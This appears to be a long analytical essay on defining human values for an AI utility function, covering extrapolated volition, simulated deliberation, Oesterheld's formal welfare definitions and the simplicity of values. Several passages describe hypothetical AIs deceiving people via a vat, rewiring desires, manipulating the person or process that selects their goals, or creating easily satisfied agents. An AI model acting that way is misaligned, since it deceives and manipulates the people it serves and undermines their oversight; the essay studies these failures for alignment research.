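A person's wish to be better strongly affects which of their desires count. Suppose Fred decides to murder Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people. The AI examines Fred's mind and finds that the real reason is hatred. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes one day to hate nobody. In the extrapolation, his hatred fades and he comes to be horrified by the plan, so Yudkowsky doesn't count the murder as something Fred wants.

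Growing up together matters because people change their values partly by talking to one another, and an AI that extrapolated each person alone would leave this out. Muehlhauser and Helm think this provision is especially vulnerable because it requires the AI to predict a whole society and pick one of the many ways it could develop.

Three further quantities determine how much the AI trusts the result. "Spread" measures how unpredictable someone's extrapolated wishes are. "Muddle" measures how far those wishes contradict each other, for example if someone wants a banana only when they don't have one. "Distance" measures how hard it would be to explain the wish to the person as they are today. The AI considers how strong and clear a preference is as well as how many people hold it, so a strong, clear preference held by 10% of people can outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60%. For example,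 if the strengths were 7 and 1, multiplying them by the percentages would give totals of 70 and 60.

The AI needs less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Suppose there is an 80% chance that people's distant future selves would attach huge value to cheesecake, for reasons nobody today could understand. Yudkowsky thinks this is a poor reason to make people fill their lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop them destroying the cheesecakes they have. If the whole extrapolation becomes too chaotic, the AI calls a programmer or shuts down.

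He intended this only as a starting point. The AI would determine what definition humanity would want, and could replace the original with it. Within two days of finishing the essay, he decided that the rules about agreement might make it too hard for people to agree on replacing them. The essay gives no formula for spread, muddle or distance, and he expected to replace these terms with something more elegant. So nobody can say how long the definition would be, although its description in English fits into a sentence.

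### A person in a simulated room

Christiano proposes to make the definition precise by modelling one human brain and leaving most of these choices to the modelled person. The model could be the simplest program that fits a recording of the person's brain. The definition places the modelled person in a simulated environment with an immensely powerful computer. They deliberate for as long as they need, and the AI maximises whatever utility function they finally write down.

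The person doesn't need to know what is valuable when they start. They could spend the first century on philosophy, run copies of themselves to check their work, and simulate other people to get their opinions. They could even design a better process of reflection and let it take over.

A program for this definition has to include the recording, the rule for fitting a model to it, and a description of the room, the computer and the place where the answer will appear. It doesn't need a separate list of the person's values, because the recording supplies them. Similarly, the rules of chess fit on a page but determine the best move in more than 10⁴⁰ positions. A list of those moves would be very long, and listing human values by hand would be difficult for the same reason. Yudkowsky imagines a human utility function with 245 components, of which a list of ten great moral principles captures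 at most ten, whereas a simulated person would have all 245.

Shortening the specification in this way increases the computation needed. Suppose that simulating a brain takes 10¹⁵ operations a second, one of a wide range of estimates. A thousand years of one person's thought takes about 3 × 10²⁵ operations, and a thousand years for eight billion people takes about 2.5 × 10³⁵. The AI needs the result of only one such run if the person writes down a general function, but it needs a separate run for every history if the person rates histories one at a time. These figures leave out the simulated computer, which could easily use more operations than all the people combined.

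Defenders reply that the AI can estimate what the person would write without running the simulation, as people can already do to some extent. We can be fairly sure, for example, that the person wouldn't ask for human extinction. An AI as intelligent as we are could presumably work this out too, and could learn more by watching and questioning real people. But an AI trying to get a more exact answer might turn a large part of the universe into computers, and kill the people the answer was meant to help.

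The simulated person might use the powerful computer to predict the AI, perhaps to test a draft of the utility function. The AI's behaviour would then affect what the person writes, so the AI could behave in the simulation in a way that persuades them to set an easy goal. A person who never simulated the AI or took input from it would be safer but less able to check their work.

Muehlhauser and Helm ask whether an AI can run such a procedure without doing unacceptable harm. A sufficiently detailed model of a person may be conscious, so centuries in a simulated room could be a terrible life. The person may also go mad, and the AI would then maximise whatever they wrote in that state.

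### Comparing lives from the inside

To rank two lives, an ideal adviser has to know what each would be like. In 1994 David Sobel argued that no single mind may be able to know this about every life a person could lead. Reading about a life may not be enough, since words can fail to convey an experience to someone who has had nothing like it. If the adviser lives the lives one after another, each life changes how the next one feels. In Sobel's example, an adviser who remembers many other lives cannot find out what it is like to be an Amish person who doesn't know what else society has to offer. The adviser could forget each life before starting the next, but would eventually have to recover all the memories at once and weigh them fairly.

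Sobel also suggested that the adviser might see the real person's life much as we would see life after severe brain damage, and conclude that the person would be better off dead. In 1995, Connie Rosati made the related objection that someone able to appreciate every possible life must lack the traits that make real people suited to some lives and not others. If a shy man's adviser could enjoy being a politician, it isn't obvious why the shy man should trust the adviser's ranking of lives.

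Railton can answer part of this, because his adviser says what the shy man should want given that he is shy. Another option is to use many advisers, with a separate copy of the person experiencing each life and reporting on it. But the copy who lives as a monk and the copy who lives as a politician may mean different things by 9 out of 10, so comparing copies of one person raises the same difficulty as comparing Chris with Dorothy.

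The objection is more serious for a theory of well-being than for a proposal for AI, because a philosopher who defines a person's good this way needs the adviser to judge the lives of monks and politicians correctly. An AI designer can tolerate mistakes of that size as long as the adviser reliably ranks both lives above the destruction of humanity.

### When the order of reflection matters

Two people who start with the same values and hear the same arguments may still end up disagreeing if they hear them in a different order. Suppose a woman accepts any argument that fits what she has already accepted. One argument says that animals matter as much as humans, and another says that only creatures able to make promises matter. She will accept whichever she hears first and reject the other. Twenty arguments can be heard in about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orders, and the idea of full information doesn't specify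 which to use.

Yudkowsky acknowledges that, in his own example, a hunter-gatherer named Fred who had never heard of computers would need years of education before he could say what an AI should do. Slightly different educations would produce different Freds, who would probably design different AIs. One critic of the proposal doubts that extrapolation will be coherent, because small differences early in a chain of reflection may grow into large ones.

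Social influence makes idealised preferences harder to define. One commenter on *25 min talk on metaethical ai with questions from stuart* suggests that basic norms leave people's moral views largely undetermined, and that competition for status in their social environment shapes much of what remains. This competition can also make people want to protect their views from further reflection. A definition that extrapolates people's views only as they wish would have to respect that desire and return the views they hold today.

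The natural response is to run many versions of the reflection and use what they agree on. If 990 out of 1,000 versions object to turning people into paperclips, the AI can rely on that. If they split evenly over private property, Yudkowsky would leave the question open for people to decide later. But a utility function must give every history a number. The program could average the ratings, but averaging favours compromises. If half the versions rate one society at 1 and another at 0, and the other half do the opposite, each society averages 0.5. A third society that every version rates at 0.6 will then win, although no version rates it highest.

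### Many ways to idealise

Idealised preferences have problems beyond the order of arguments. In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith examines the view that what you should value depends on what an idealised version of you would value. This view had been something like his best guess about the nature of value, but he finds it circular, indeterminate and too passive.

Suppose one procedure gives Fred a thousand years alone with a library, another gives him ten years among friends, and the two leave him with different values. He could pick the procedure that his idealised self would pick, but he would already need a procedure to work out who that self is. He could go by his present attitudes, but they may not favour either procedure, or they may conflict. Even if he has a clear opinion about procedures, it is hard to see why it should overrule his opinions about kindness or justice.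 Another objection is that the view makes Fred too passive, because it treats his values as something for him to discover, when he may have to create them by deciding.

Carlsmith also describes a vastly enhanced idealised self, which he calls "galaxy Joe". If he could create either galaxy Joe's favourite world or a world of happy puppies, he thinks the puppies would be the safer choice, because he can at least see what is good about them. He concludes that people can choose how much authority to give the verdicts of hypothetical selves, but those verdicts aren't a privileged standard of value.

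Tomasik accepts that different procedures may produce significantly different results, but thinks picking a plausible one is still better than having none. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay proposes small steps, each of which the previous version of the person approves. The first steps, such as removing the threat of a catastrophe that leaves people no time to think, are fairly easy to agree on. Later steps raise the hard questions again. Yudkowsky recognises that different starting definitions might lead to different final ones, and is content with any of them as long as people end up somewhere good to live.

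This attitude is reasonable for an engineer, since an AI needs an acceptable goal more than it needs the uniquely correct one. But the engineer still needs a way to tell which results are acceptable. The choice of procedure could determine what happens to everyone, yet it adds almost nothing to the length of the definition, since naming one procedure out of a thousand takes only about 10 bits.

### Changing what people want

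Even a perfect procedure can fail in a way that resembles the vats. Suppose the people of a town want a bridge. An AI that maximises preference satisfaction can build one, or it can alter the townspeople so that they want the river as it is. They get what they want in both cases, and the second may be much easier.

Muehlhauser and Helm think two features of human desires make such rewiring tempting. Each person's preferences are incoherent, so no world could satisfy them all, and some people can get what they want only if others don't. The AI could remove both problems by giving people new desires. The philosopher David Chalmers has warned against an AI that fulfils our values by changing them.

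Idealisation alone doesn't prevent this. The rewired townspeople may know every relevant fact, reason perfectly and still want the river without a bridge. If the program idealises whoever exists at the end of a history, it will give that history a very high score.

One repair, which Hibbard's corrected design also uses, is to let only people as they are now judge. LessWrong ties what is right to a person's mind as it is now. If you took a pill that made you want to kill people, killing wouldn't become right. You would just want something other than what is right. In the program, this means judging every history with the same set of old scans. The town then gets its bridge, and the definition needs little more than an added date.

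The date excludes everyone born later and any later changes of mind. A girl who wants to be a dancer when the AI scans her may prefer medicine at 20. The AI will help her study medicine only if her younger self, on reflection, would have wanted it to respect her later wishes. Most people would probably want this for themselves and their children. But they would presumably want it to respect only changes that come about in the right way, so the program still depends on their view of which influences are legitimate.

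Tomasik counts the preferences of future selves directly. He argues that a man shouldn't risk HIV for a moment's pleasure because his later selves would strongly prefer not to have the disease. This handles rash decisions well, but it again gives the AI an incentive to create future selves who are easy to satisfy.

Another repair includes people's preferences about their own preferences. In Muehlhauser and Helm's examples, Mary wants cake but wishes she didn't, and Ryan has lost his desire for his wife after a brain injury and wishes he had it back. An AI that took account of such wishes could help Mary and Ryan change, while leaving alone the townspeople who don't want it to alter them. The program needs a rule for how far the higher preference overrides the lower one, and it still needs the date, because the AI could rewire both kinds of preference at once. The repair also permits changes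 that other people would find appalling, such as removing the conscience of someone who wishes to be rid of it.

An AI that is still learning what people want may also try to influence what they ask for. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) describes a conflict between learning future values and following current ones, which can motivate an AI to manipulate the process that selects its values. Suppose an AI will pursue whatever people ask for next year, and thinks they are equally likely to ask for forests or cities. It expects to score 100 for forests and 300 for cities. Its expected score is therefore 200 if it leaves people alone, but 300 if it persuades them to ask for cities.

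Armstrong's solution is an "indifferent" agent. In this example, the designers could add 200 to the AI's score whenever people ask for forests, so that it gets 300 either way and gains nothing by persuading them. But with only that correction, the AI would also have no reason to find out what people want, or to stop somebody else from manipulating the answer.

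## Two formal definitions compared

Caspar Oesterheld has written a preference definition and a hedonic definition as formulas over the same model of the physical world, so we can compare them term by term. The preference definition came first, in *Formalizing preference utilitarianism in physical world models* (Oesterheld, 2015), which notes that economists who formalised utilitarianism took a list of agents and their utility functions as given. A purely physical world has no such list, so the formula has to specify what counts as an agent and how to determine its utility function.

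### Agents in a world of cells

Oesterheld's model world is a cellular automaton. It consists of cells, each in one of a finite number of states, and a rule that determines the state of every cell at the next time step from the current arrangement. In the best-known example, Conway's Game of Life, each cell on a square grid is alive or dead. A live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are, and every other cell is dead at the next step. Patterns in this world can travel and build other patterns, but agents and goals are not part of the rule.

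A structure is any finite set of cells together with their states. The welfare of a structure a in a history h is

U(a) = Σᵤ P(u|a) u(h).

The sum runs over all possible utility functions u. P(u|a) is the probability that a's goal is to maximise u, and u(h) is the score that u gives the history. Oesterheld gets the probability from Bayes' theorem:

P(u|a) = P(a|u) P(u) / P(a).

A physical structure has no label stating its true goal, so he asks what someone might have chosen it for. He imagines a roughly rational chooser who wants to maximise u and decides what to put in those cells. P(a|u) is the chance that this chooser picks a, which is small if many other structures would do just as well. For example, disorder increases around living things, but it also increases without them, so we don't conclude that they want it.

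P(u) is the plausibility of the goal before we look at the structure. Oesterheld suggests Ray Solomonoff's prior, which favours utility functions with short programs. Roughly, each extra bit halves the probability. If a utility function that values the environment takes 20 more bits than one that is indifferent to everything, it starts out about a million times less probable. To assign probability 0.8 to a woman caring about the environment and 0.2 to her caring about nothing, we would need a chooser with environmental aims to be about 4.2 million times as likely to pick her as a chooser with no aims would be.

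This prior stops the formula from attributing elaborate goals to very small things. In the Game of Life, a square of four live cells stays the same unless something disturbs it, so someone might say it wants those four cells alive. Naming their position in a grid of a trillion cells takes about 40 bits. A chooser with no aims would pick the square one time in 16, so the evidence can favour the goal by at most a factor of 16. The odds that the square has this goal are therefore at most about one in 69 billion.

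Larger structures can pass the test too easily. In an automaton whose cells never change, a slab of 100 live cells is ideal for someone who wants as many live cells as possible. If that goal takes 20 bits more to specify than indifference, the odds that the slab has the goal rather than being indifferent are about 2⁸⁰ to 1. By the same reasoning, a slab of dead cells would count as wanting dead cells. An AI could then satisfy nearly everything in this world by leaving the whole grid dead.

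Oesterheld anticipates this kind of problem and warns that trivial agents with trivial preferences might dominate the comparison of histories. niplav (2023) raises a similar objection to preference utilitarianism in general. If we infer preferences from behaviour alone, every physical system has them, and a system in equilibrium seems to have fulfilled them.

Oesterheld scores a whole history by adding up U(a) over every structure at every time step. He relies on the formula to classify rocks and empty space as almost certainly indifferent, so that they contribute nothing. But the sum counts a brain and the same brain without one cell as separate structures. It therefore counts a brain of a million cells at least a million and one times, and a bigger brain more often. The formula has no term that removes these overlaps.

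The sum also includes everyone who ever exists, so an AI could raise it by creating agents who are easy to satisfy. niplav expects the physical system that most strongly prefers to exist might look like a bacterium-sized web of diamond. Some preferences could be for as many copies of themselves as possible to exist, and an AI that created the copies would satisfy all of them.

### Anna and the vat

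Oesterheld, in *Towards a Formalization of Hedonic Well-being in Physicalist World Models*, a short paper from 2018 that has not gone through peer review, keeps most of this formula and changes one term. He adopts a form of attitudinal hedonism on which people are happy to the extent that they believe their preferences are fulfilled. The new definition is

H(a) = Σᵤ P(u|a) E[u(h)|a].

E[u(h)|a] is the expected value of u, given only that a structure in the state a exists. The idea is that a brain state contains the belief that the ice caps are intact if brains usually get into that state by learning that they are. Someone in that state probably believes this even when it is false.

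Oesterheld's example is Anna, whose main goal in life is to preserve the environment. She has read books and statistics, visited the Arctic and talked to experts, and she remembers parts of what she learned. If those memories imply that the environment is in a poor state, the formula counts her as unhappy.

The two definitions can give different results, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose there is a 0.8 probability that Anna cares about the environment and a 0.2 probability that she cares about nothing. If she cares about nothing, her utility function is constant, and we can set it to 0. The environment's condition is measured from 0 to 1. An AI can either tell Anna the truth about it or put her in a vat that feeds her false news.

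| Anna's situation | True value | Value her state implies | U | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good environment, accurate news | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Ruined environment, deceiving vat | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.08 | 0.72 |
| Ruined environment, accurate news | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Good environment, false bad news | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.72 | 0.08 |

In the deceiving vat, U is 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 and H is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. An AI that maximises H is indifferent between restoring the environment and faking the news, so it will do whichever is easier. An AI that maximises U gains nothing by faking the news.

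The choice of 0 for indifference matters. If the constant were 0.5, every score in the table would rise by 0.1, and a thing that cared about nothing would score 0.5. The AI could then do well by filling the world with such things.

This vat differs from one that keeps brains in bliss by stimulation. If electrodes made Anna feel wonderful but she still knew that the environment was ruined, H would stay at 0.08. The AI could get a high score from stimulation alone only with a brain that mainly wants to feel wonderful, which it could build.

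### When most such brains are deceived

E[u(h)|a] depends on how often brains in Anna's state are right, and a powerful AI can change that. Suppose there are two equally likely futures. In one, the environment is at 0.9 and contains a single Anna, who has received accurate good news. In the other, the environment is at 0.1 and the AI has made 99 brains in exactly Anna's state, all of them deceived.

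If we weight the two futures equally, the expected value is 0.5 and H is 0.4 for each brain. If we weight every brain equally, only one in 100 is right, so the expected value falls to 0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.1 = 0.108, and H to about 0.09. If we use the probabilities from before anyone built the AI, when hardly any brains were in deceiving vats, the expected value stays near 0.9 and H near 0.72. Oesterheld's formula doesn't specify which of these probabilities to use.

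Counting every brain removes most of what the AI gains from each deception, but it is hard to defend as a measure of happiness. Anna is equally confident and equally pleased however many other brains share her state. A hedonist should therefore prefer the older probabilities, which track what Anna believes, but those probabilities reward the AI for deceiving her.

### Reading beliefs from a brain

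Oesterheld admits that people can't read all the information in their own bodies. Anna's blood might contain traces of a pollutant from which a chemist could infer that her local river is poisoned. The formula would then assign her less happiness, even if she had never heard of the pollutant. Similarly, scars from the surgery might reveal that she is in a vat. Strictly speaking, her state implies 0.9 only if the structure that the formula evaluates contains no such evidence.

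He suggests looking at the algorithm a brain carries out instead of its full physical state. That would exclude the pollutant and the scars. But deciding which algorithm a physical system carries out is a hard problem.

People also draw bad conclusions from information they do have. In another of his examples, Bob knows accident statistics that give him a 0.01% chance of dying in a car crash next year. He thinks he is an unusually good driver and puts the chance at 0.0001%. Since Bob would rather not die in a crash, he is happier than the formula implies.

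The formula also treats old and new beliefs alike. Winning the lottery makes people much happier at first, but once they have known for years that they are rich, that knowledge adds little to their happiness. Oesterheld considers counting only recent changes in belief, which would require a rule for deciding which earlier brain belonged to the same person. He also considers giving more weight to whatever the person is thinking about now.

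Inferring beliefs from behaviour instead is difficult, as McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) show in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*. They treat a system as an agent if it acts optimally to make some success event happen at least once, in an environment it supposedly believes it is in. Every system has at least one such interpretation, possibly a trivial one, and most have many. Each interpretation pairs a goal with beliefs, so changing one usually means changing the other.

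Their results are especially awkward for a definition of happiness as believed success. If a system acts optimally under one interpretation, then after each new observation it can always be interpreted as believing that it has not yet succeeded. This is because its actions make no difference in the cases where it has already succeeded, so its best plan depends only on the other cases. In this framework, a happy agent and an unhappy one could therefore behave identically.

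*Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) also proposes looking inside the system, to check whether its physical dynamics are consistent with holding beliefs about hidden facts and acting optimally on them. But the test starts from a specified problem that the system might be solving, so someone has to supply the candidate goals.

### Happiness when the rewards are given

A definition of happiness can be much shorter if the agent already has a reward signal. Daswani and Leike (2015), in *A Definition of Happiness for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, define an agent's happiness at time t as

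rₜ + γV(h′) − V(h).

Here rₜ is the reward the agent has just received, V(h) is its estimate of future rewards before this step, V(h′) is its estimate afterwards, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. Researchers call this quantity the temporal difference error, and many learning programs use it to correct their estimates. Daswani and Leike equate pleasure with the reward and happiness with the temporal difference error.

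They illustrate the difference with Mary, an airline passenger who gets a free drink just before the engines fail. Suppose the drink is worth 1, her estimate of future rewards falls from 50 to 5, and γ is 0.9. Her happiness is 1 + 4.5 − 50 = −44.5. If she had expected a crash all along, her estimate would stay at 5, and the drink would make her happiness slightly positive, at 1 + 4.5 − 5 = 0.5.

One reason the paper gives for not equating happiness with reward is that adding 1,000 to every reward leaves the agent's choices unchanged. The extra reward cancels out of the paper's happiness formula once the agent has adjusted its estimates. Multiplying every reward by ten still multiplies the agent's happiness by ten, so only the sign of happiness is useful for comparing agents.

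Daswani and Leike prove that an agent which knows its environment perfectly has an expected happiness of zero. If an AI maximised happiness as they define it, giving such an agent a better life wouldn't increase it on average, but creating agents that are pessimistic about their future rewards would. For example, if rewards lie between 0 and 1, γ is 0.9 and an agent's estimate of its future rewards is stuck at −100, its happiness is at least 10 at every step. They point out that such an agent wouldn't act sensibly. They intended the definition as a first step towards ethical standards for treating learning programs, and they set aside whether the programs feel anything.

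They tested it on data from Rutledge, Skandali and colleagues (2014), in *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being*. In the laboratory version, 26 people in a scanner made 150 choices between a sure amount of money and a gamble, and rated their happiness after every two or three choices. The researchers modelled the ratings as

Happiness(t) = w₀ + w₁ Σⱼ γᵗ⁻ʲ CRⱼ + w₂ Σⱼ γᵗ⁻ʲ EVⱼ + w₃ Σⱼ γᵗ⁻ʲ RPEⱼ.

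The sums run over the choices j up to t. CR is the sure reward if the person took it, EV is the average payout of the gamble if they chose that instead, and RPE is the gamble's result minus its average payout. The forgetting factor γ averaged 0.61, so £1 won five choices ago had about 8% of the effect of £1 won just now. The researchers fitted γ and the four weights separately for each person.

The model explained 47% of the variation in an average person's ratings. Participants' money rose from £20 to an average of £28.51, but their happiness didn't rise with it. Rutledge and colleagues conclude that momentary happiness reflects whether things are going better than expected, not how well they are going. They found the same pattern of weights in 18,420 people who played a version of the game on their phones.

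On the phone data, Daswani and Leike's formula had an average correlation of 0.56 with reported happiness. The Rutledge model reached 0.60, and a model that only added up recent rewards reached 0.59. Daswani and Leike call the comparison inconclusive because the expected reward in the game was close to zero, which made reward and surprise nearly the same.

The Rutledge equation is short enough to put in a utility function, but an AI that maximised it would constantly threaten people with disasters and then call them off. The researchers suggest that passengers might feel better about a one-hour delay if they first heard of a 50% chance of a six-hour one. Using weights from an earlier experiment, 0.35 for EV and 0.8 for RPE, and ignoring forgetting, the warning contributes 0.35 × (−3) = −1.05 and the relief contributes 0.8 × 2 = 1.6, for a net gain of 0.55. The laboratory experiments did not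 test the equation on disasters, since the prizes were at most £3.

Later experiments also changed which events the model should include. *The social contingency of momentary subjective well-being* (Rutledge, de Berker and colleagues, 2016) found that a partner's rewards affect happiness and that unequal outcomes lower it, even for the person who comes out ahead. *Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward* (Blain and Rutledge, 2020) separated the size of a reward from its probability. Only surprises about probability helped people learn the task, and happiness followed those rather than surprises about size.

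Researchers still use the original equation. *Language sentiment predicts changes in depressive symptoms* applies it to a task without sure rewards and treats w₀ as a person's baseline mood. The baseline has to come from the person's own ratings because the equation does not predict it.

### What the lengths show

Daswani and Leike's definition is one line long because it takes the agent, its rewards and its expectations as given. Rutledge's experimenters likewise knew the value of every gamble because they had set the prizes. Oesterheld's formulas start from a physical description that does not label agents, rewards or expectations, so comparing lengths would be unfair to him.

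His own two formulas are fairer to compare, since both take the same complete history as input and neither uses a brain scan. Both contain P(u|a), but the hedonic formula, H, is longer because it also needs a probability distribution over histories and a rule for averaging u over the histories that contain a brain in the right state. This might add little code, because a programmer could adapt the Solomonoff prior that the formula already uses for goals.

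Oesterheld assumes that pleasure consists in believing that one's preferences are fulfilled. If so, the program has to find those preferences before it can find any pleasure. If pleasure is instead a felt quality, the program wouldn't need to find any preferences, and the comparison between Oesterheld's formulas would be irrelevant.

The comparison doesn't show that H itself is more complex than U, since a written definition only sets an upper bound on complexity. For example, "the last digit of ten times the number of primes below n" contains the whole definition of counting primes and adds two more steps, but the answer is always 0. Similarly, a short program may be able to compute H without computing anyone's preferences, although nobody has found one.

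Even the upper bounds are incomplete. Oesterheld concedes that P(a|u) requires a theory of rational choice, and philosophers disagree about which theory is right. The Solomonoff prior is uncomputable, and applying the formulas to the real world would require knowing about every particle and translating cells into physics. He also sets aside how to compare strengths of preference between people, though he mentions limiting utilities to between 0 and 1.

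### Adding idealisation

Neither formula improves anyone's preferences. P(u|a) describes what Anna wants now, even if she would change her mind after a month's thought.

Learning the true state of the environment would be enough to make the two definitions agree for Anna, provided she still cared about the same things. E[u(h)|a] would become u(h), so H would equal U. In the deceiving vat, both would be 0.08. On this theory of pleasure, happiness corrected for false beliefs is the same as satisfaction of the person's present preferences.

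Accounting for reflection also requires changing P(u|a) to P(u|R(a)), where R is the step that improves her information and reasoning. Suppose she concludes that she really cared about wild animals, whose lives are going fairly well despite the damage, at 0.6. With the same probability of 0.8, her score rises from 0.08 to 0.48. The change adds only one symbol to the formula, but a program would also need the code for R.

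The MetaEthical.AI project tries to write that code. *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment* describes a program that assumes unlimited computing power and a complete causal model of the world and the adult human brains in it. For each brain, the program looks for a decision algorithm that matches the brain's causal structure, compresses its behaviour well and interprets it charitably. It then considers many ways the person's values might develop, giving more weight to those that better satisfy the person's own standards for making decisions, so long as they don't distort the values in unrelated ways.

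To combine people's improved utility functions, the program expresses each one in terms of events in the world. *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley* compares the combined function to a centre of gravity between the individual ones.

One commenter expected the code to contain steps that nobody knows how to do, such as mapping a brain to the values of its rational self. The project's author replied that only Kolmogorov complexity was uncomputable, that a finite approximation could replace it, and that the rest was just astronomically slow. About 42% of the procedures had automated tests, mostly the easier ones, so the code may contain errors whose correction would make it longer.

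Another reader found a gap in the method of combining people's preferences. The program ranked outcomes from best to worst, which doesn't determine whether a middling outcome is better than a 50/50 gamble between the best and the worst. An AI acting under uncertainty faces such choices all the time. The author agreed that the utility functions would have to cover gambles as well as outcomes.

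## Whether people's considered values are simple

If people who had reflected for long enough wanted only pleasure, a program that worked out their idealised preferences would arrive at the pleasure function. Designers would then not need to model anyone's reflection.

The argument that people's considered values are not simple has three premises: evolution gave people many separate motives, these motives don't all serve a single end, and people would keep a large share of them after thinking carefully. Wei Dai grants that people's present motives are complicated, but he doubts that people would keep them after reflection.

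### Where the motives came from

Yudkowsky gives an evolutionary explanation in *Thou Art Godshatter* (2007). Natural selection has one criterion, inclusive genetic fitness, roughly the number of copies of its genes that an organism passes on or helps its relatives pass on. In principle, an animal could have this as its only goal. It would eat because it had worked out that food leads to descendants, give up sweets once they stopped improving its fitness, and take no interest in sex with contraception. Humans do not work this way, and nobody had the concept of inclusive fitness before the twentieth century.

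Yudkowsky's explanation is that rewards evolved long before planning. An animal that eats sugary food in autumn can store fat, survive the winter, mate in spring and have young in summer. It can't follow that chain of causes, so its genes build a brain that finds sugar rewarding. Other rewards evolved for building nests, driving off rivals, helping siblings and forming alliances. When human ancestors became able to plan, they planned how to get the things that already rewarded them. Replacing all these rewards with one explicit goal would have meant redesigning the brain all at once, which evolution can't do. Humans therefore ended up with many separate desires, which Yudkowsky calls "a thousand shards of desire".

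This explains why one simple criterion could produce creatures with many motives. It is a weaker objection to hedonism, because a hedonist can say that evolution attached the same feeling to many different triggers.

### Whether the motives serve one end

To show that people value more than a feeling, Yudkowsky quotes the philosopher William Frankena's list of things that many people and cultures seem to value for their own sake. It has more than thirty entries, including pleasure, health, truth, beauty, friendship, fairness, achievement, freedom, novelty and a good reputation. Most people still want freedom and friendship when offered a quicker route to the same pleasure, which suggests that they don't want these things only for the pleasure they bring.

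Yudkowsky thinks the long list of things people value has no short explanation, partly because items such as friendship seem hard to define in a way that separates the valuable forms from the worthless ones. He contrasts values with knowledge. Natural selection rewarded human ancestors for finding fruit and avoiding poisonous snakes, yet their descendants can predict the motions of planets. They can do this because answering factual questions has a simple core, which is to prefer simple hypotheses that match the evidence. Yudkowsky thinks values have no such core, so an AI that behaves well in three kinds of situation may behave badly in a fourth.

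But before Newton, someone could have listed facts about tides, falling apples and planets, and concluded that motion had no simple core either. Yudkowsky accepts that nobody can settle the matter without a clear account of what makes something valuable. His example of such an account is reflective equilibrium, the state in which a person's general principles no longer conflict with their judgements about particular cases.

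Luke Muehlhauser has argued from neuroscience that people want things other than pleasure, since they can want something without liking it. This is good evidence that people don't only pursue pleasure, but weak evidence of what they would want on reflection. Someone who noticed they craved something they didn't enjoy would probably want to be rid of the craving.

### How far counting helps

Yudkowsky argues that very few long strings have short programs, and he means this to count against every proposed simplification of human values at once. But people's considered values aren't a string drawn at random. Suppose we give a 5% probability to evolution and reflection together tending to produce values with short descriptions, and a 50% probability to human values being simple if so. The overall probability of simple values is then at least 2.5%, however rare compressible strings are. We therefore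 can't conclude much from the counting argument until we know what kind of process produces considered values. Evolution seems to have given people many separate motives, but people who reflect on their values often look for one principle behind many judgements, so reflection might unify some of those motives.

### What reflection might discard

*What's wrong with simplicity of value* (Dai, 2011) raises the possibility that people's considered values are simple. Dai borrows the idea that people's actual values are the ones they would endorse in reflective equilibrium. Most of their apparent values could then be mere behaviour. For example, someone with Tourette's syndrome may swear at random, but nobody would write that into a utility function. Some of the brain's complexity is clearly irrelevant to what people value, and the dispute is about how much.

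One commenter asked whether Dai would really discard boredom, sympathy for other people, and the wish that no outside agent arrange his life too thoroughly. Dai thought that he might. He sometimes wished he were less easily bored. When he asked himself why he would object to a future in which people happily repeated one experience for ever, he found that he disliked things that look too easy. The only reason he could find for this dislike was a wish to show others that he liked a challenge, and he didn't want to base his values on that.

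Dai also thinks that "discard" is the wrong word, because people have to create a utility function out of their intuitions rather than prune one they already have. They therefore need a reason for everything they put in. This favours short functions, since boredom is left out unless someone can justify including it. But pleasure needs a justification too. People may be able to say only that pleasure obviously matters, and others will say the same about friendship.

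A later commenter argued that reflection ranks motives but rarely discards them. A novelist may stop reading funny websites because they interfere with the novel, but still be glad to read them when the day's writing is done. On this view, a good life contains both things people approve of and things they just like, and reflection may simplify what they approve of but never what they like. A hedonist could accept that reflection never simplifies what people like, though, because a rule can count whatever people like without listing it.

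### Reasons to expect complicated values anyway

Another commenter argued that people's values are complex, without predicting what anyone would conclude on reflection. Few possible goals are simple. An agent built around an explicit goal might well have a simple one, but the human brain is full of accidental detail. The commenter said that expecting this detail to amount to a simple rule is like expecting the air molecules in a room to gather in one corner in a regular grid.

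Someone else asked why minds should resemble gases more than mathematics, where simple structures are common. The comparison with a gas seems fair for the brain's wiring, but less so for the results of deliberate thought, since messy brains produced short laws of physics. But physicists had a simple world to discover, and there may be nothing similar for values. A related reply in the thread was that the usual arguments for Occam's razor apply to facts but not to values. People who feel that morality ought to be simple may be applying a habit from science where the reasons for it don't hold.

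Some values may also survive reflection because they make people resist losing them. A person who wants varied experiences will object to reflection that would leave them content with one, and a mother won't willingly reason her way out of loving her children. A sceptic replied that many beliefs also make people resist losing them, which is no reason to keep those beliefs. That is a good reply if people can be wrong about what is valuable. But if value depends only on what people would endorse, a desire they would refuse to give up after any amount of reflection is one of their values.

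Considered values may be simple for some people and complex for others. Someone who starts with a strong intuition that morality is simple may end up with simple values, while someone who guards against simplification will not. Dai thinks the evolutionary argument was supposed to show that anyone who believes their own values are simple is objectively wrong. If reflection can lead people to different values, defenders of complexity may only be able to say that the plans of someone with simple values would be bad according to the defenders' own values. Even if a few people have simple values, an AI that combines everyone's considered preferences would probably still need a complicated utility function to represent everyone else's.

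### Whether hedonism is much simpler

Even a committed utilitarian has to make choices about matters such as duplicate minds and infinite worlds. One commenter cited these choices as evidence that the supposedly simple theories are complex too. Dai replied that this makes all values complex, but doesn't show that human values are much more complex than those of a pleasure maximiser.

If, for illustration, making hedonism precise required answering 20 questions with four defensible options each, there would be about 10¹² versions of it, and specifying one would take 40 bits. Specifying human values might also take 40 bits, or it might take millions.

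The commenter accepted Dai's point, and was more confident that every precise theory is complex than that evolution had made human values complex. But the commenter thought a desire for variety seems hardly more arbitrary than the details of a hedonism that answers all those questions, so reflection would probably keep both or reject both. Anyone who discards boredom as an accident of evolution will still have to make choices about duplicates that seem just as arbitrary.

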